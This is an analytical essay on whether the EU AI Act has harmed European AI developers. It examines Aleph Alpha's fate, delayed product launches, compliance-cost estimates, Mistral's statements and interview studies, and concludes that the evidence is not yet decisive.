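The AI Index also counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by criteria such as performance and citations. It counted 21 from the EU in 2023, against 61 from the United States and 15 from China. For 2024 it counted three from Europe, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. This is the worst figure for defenders of the Act, and its timing is consistent with developers giving up once the law was certain. But the GPAI duties did not begin until August 2025, and most of the 2024 models would have faced only documentation and copyright duties.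 The count also depends heavily on which models Epoch considers notable, so small numbers can change a lot from year to year.

### What became of Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha is the closest match to the company forecasters feared losing. It announced a funding round of over $500 million in late 2023, while it was lobbying against rules for models, although part of the money was research, business and licensing commitments. In September 2024 it stopped competing to build large language models and turned to software that lets customers use other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, lost his job as chief executive in October 2025, and the company cut about 50 jobs in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

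In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and its German peer Aleph Alpha announced that they would combine. The companies of Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, committed €500 million (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their agreement in September, but regulators still had to approve the deal. The new company will use Cohere's name, have head offices in Toronto and Berlin, and keep Heidelberg as a research centre (Soltys, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

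Andrulis gave commercial reasons for abandoning large models. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," he told Fortune (2024), and he cited the field's consolidation and the cost of computing. He had no evident reason to hide a regulatory cause, since executives can usually blame the government for a retreat without much risk. In early 2024 he had also said of the final text that "the current version of the AI Act is fine".

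Start-ups outside the EU had similar trouble. Several prominent American ones gave up ambitious plans when their founders took jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-financed companies in the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, had also faltered or stopped making major models. Aleph Alpha's retreat therefore looks like part of a wider retreat by companies that could not afford the computing power needed to compete.

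The sale to Cohere is also weak evidence that the Act drove a company abroad. Cohere wanted Aleph Alpha's contracts with German public bodies, and it must follow the same rules as any other provider when it puts models on the EU market. In October Cohere (2026) announced that it was seeking CAD 7 billion to meet demand for "sovereign" AI, which lets customers keep control of their data. Still, Europe lost control of one of its two best-known developers, and anyone who cares mainly about technological independence can reasonably count that as a loss, whatever the cause.

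### Products that came late or not at all

The clearest harm to Europeans has been that American companies have held back products from the EU, usually for some months. The June 2023 letter did not mention this.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Opened in July 2023, two months after about 180 other countries | Talks with data protection authorities |
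| Meta's AI assistant | Planned for summer 2024, launched in reduced form in March 2025 | The Irish data protection regulator's request not to train on users' posts yet |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU companies | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in April 2025, about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms |
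| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, under three months after the US | No particular law |

None of these companies named the AI Act as the cause. The GDPR held up Google and Meta's assistant, and Apple said that the competition law might force it to open its software to rivals in ways that would weaken privacy. Meta's phrase about an unpredictable environment could cover the AI Act, but reporters who asked about it were told that the problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. All five delays began before the duties for general-purpose AI applied.

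Companies have reasons to blame delays on a law they dislike, and Apple was openly in dispute with the Commission over the Digital Markets Act at the time. A company may also delay a product because translation or local testing isn't finished, without saying so. The UK got Sora as late as the EU did.

The Llama restriction probably did the most damage, because it prevented European firms from building on free models that their American competitors could use. But it also created an opening for Mistral, which released an open model for images in September 2024. A European developer may benefit from a delay that hurts European users, but the forecasts treated the two as having the same interests.

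### What the high-risk rules were expected to cost

Most of the published cost estimates concern the high-risk rules. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A study that consultants prepared for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would also need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

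In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. It relied on the consultants' finding that compliance could add 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, objected that 17 per cent was the maximum, for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. Applying those shares would reduce the think tank's total to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

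That correction is sound if the Commission was right about how many systems are high-risk. The German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, and at least a third thought their own systems would be high-risk. Sixteen per cent said they were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. Start-ups may have misread a draft that was still changing, and companies considering a move often stay. The survey still suggests that firms saw more risk to themselves than the official figures implied.

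DigitalEurope's figure of over €300,000 for one AI-enabled product is close to the top of the consultants' range for a new quality management system. A company pays most of that once and can then use the system for other products. Nobody can check these estimates against real spending yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

### What the GPAI rules cost

Much less is known about the costs of the GPAI rules. Developers do not usually report what they spend on compliance, and only spending they would not otherwise have made counts as a cost of the rules. Many would test their largest models for dangerous capabilities even without the Act.

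Suppose, using assumed figures, that a developer of a systemic-risk model employs 20 people on compliance at €150,000 a year each and spends another €2 million a year on outside evaluators and extra tests. Its compliance would cost €5 million a year.

- In September 2026 this would have been 0.17 per cent of the money Mistral had just raised.
- In June 2023 it would have been nearly 5 per cent of its first round, and the 20 people would have been about as many as the whole company employed that year.

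Mistral had no model above the threshold in 2023, so it would not have faced these duties under the final Act. Parliament's draft would have imposed comparable duties on Mistral from its first model, so the companies' objection to that draft was reasonable, though "prohibit" was an exaggeration. Under the final Act, two or three people could probably handle a small developer's duties, and an open-source developer has less to do.

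Lost time and data could be a bigger burden than salaries. A developer that respects every rights-holder's reservation has less material to train on, and one that delays a release for an outside evaluation gives its competitors a few more weeks. The maximum fine for a company with a small turnover is €15 million, a seventh of what Mistral raised in its first funding round. A young company might therefore avoid a practice that is lawful but open to challenge, while Google would have its lawyers defend it.

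As under REACH, foreign companies that sell in the EU have the same duties as European ones. The rules may still hurt a European developer more than its rivals if it depends more on European customers, since a large American company can launch at home first and in Europe later, as several did.

### What the start-ups said afterwards

Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" soon after the deal, when he was still defending some of his interests. Around then he also said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, Corporate Europe Observatory reported. In July 2023, a few weeks after signing the letter against Parliament's text, Mistral had already said that it intended to comply fully with the Act. The Irish Times commentary *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) suggested that this might help the company succeed where earlier European technology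 projects had failed.

By March 2025 Mensch thought the law might have been premature and too focused on technology, but he saw bigger problems in the fragmentation of the European market and the limited ambition of European companies in adopting AI, according to Bertuzzi. In its later policy paper, Mistral AI called fragmentation Europe's "Achilles' heel" and complained that 27 regulatory landscapes could make expanding from Berlin to Paris feel harder than entering the whole American market. It also reported that 12 per cent of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI, against 25 per cent in the United States.

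The complaint about fragmentation is partly about regulation, but mostly about national rules on matters such as company law, hiring and share options. A single EU law on AI should reduce fragmentation, as long as national authorities apply the law in the same way. Mistral also had something to gain from this diagnosis. In its paper, it asked for public funding, faster visas and procurement that favours European suppliers, and a company that wants those things will put less weight on a law it can already tolerate. Mistral still asked for clearer documentation rules and systemic-risk thresholds for GPAI models.

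### The case that the harm is hidden

The critics' strongest argument is that the Act makes investors and founders hesitate, which is hard to measure. Investors seldom announce that they have decided against a European start-up, and a founder who moves to California before registering a company never appears in European figures. If the critics are right, Mistral would be an exception with unusual political support, and its success would be weak evidence about the companies that never started.

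Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) looked for this kind of effect in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. In September and October 2025 they interviewed 15 people from companies and civil society groups and held a workshop with 15 stakeholders. Some companies said they avoided high-risk AI even when that meant losing business. Others reported longer development times and more reluctant customers. Some interviewees said funders were hesitating because AI ventures looked too risky or complicated under the new rules.

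One interviewee, from the recruitment technology company Empion, said that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while there was no authority to enforce it. Several interviewees had noticed customers turning to large providers, whose products the customers assumed were more compliant. If that is common, the Act strengthens the American companies that its European critics wanted to compete with, even if no European firm closes or leaves.

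The interviewees also described a harm from placing too few duties on model developers. A small company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model needs information about that model to prove its own compliance. The Act's general duty to cooperate with such companies does not extend to GPAI providers, and open-source developers are exempt from supplying the documentation required of other providers. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that this made open models difficult to use in high-risk products. Mistral welcomed the open-source exemption but may lose customers because of it.

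Although Hacker had signed the June 2023 letter, he and his colleagues concluded that the AI Act "is not the main obstacle". Their interviewees had more trouble with the overlap between EU laws. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under several of them, and the online bank N26 estimated that about 90 per cent of one AI Act assessment duplicated what German banking rules required.

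The sample was small, and the researchers chose participants with a range of views, so it cannot show how common any of these problems are. Most complaints concerned high-risk duties, which had not yet taken effect. The complaints are good evidence that the law was causing uncertainty in 2025, but much weaker evidence about GPAI developers, few of whom took part.

In *The future of European competitiveness*, his September 2024 report for the Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi made the broader case that EU regulation holds companies back. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Mistral's paper cites the report's finding that Europe accounts for 5 per cent of global venture capital, against 52 per cent for the United States and around 40 per cent for China. The report appeared a month after the Act entered into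 force, so its figures may support Draghi's broader case but cannot show what the Act did. A year later Draghi said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the Code of Practice had helped, but he wanted the EU to pause the next stage, for high-risk systems.

### Why neither side can prove its case yet

By December 2026 the duties for general-purpose AI were sixteen months old, and a large model can take longer than that to plan, finance and train. The Commission has not yet imposed a fine or a forced withdrawal, so any effects of those measures are still to come. Supporters of the Act who cite Mistral's valuation are therefore judging rules that have hardly been enforced.

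Critics also have difficulty blaming the AI rules for the gap between Europe and the United States, which was wide before 2021. Capital, computing power and energy all contribute to it. According to Draghi's figures, European industry pays two to three times as much for electricity as American industry, which matters a great deal to a company that runs its own data centres. The GDPR had also applied for five years before ChatGPT drew attention in Europe.

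Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral pitched Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models. That worry has more to do with American policy than with the AI Act. If it brought Mistral customers and investors, the company's growth could have hidden harm from regulation that would otherwise have been visible.

The computing threshold allows a more precise test of harm than investment totals do. A developer could avoid the stricter duties by stopping training just below 10^25 operations. If European developers did this much more often than American ones, whose larger budgets make the duties easier to afford, the rules would be holding European developers back. Few companies now publish how much computing they use for training, but the AI Office can demand the figures.
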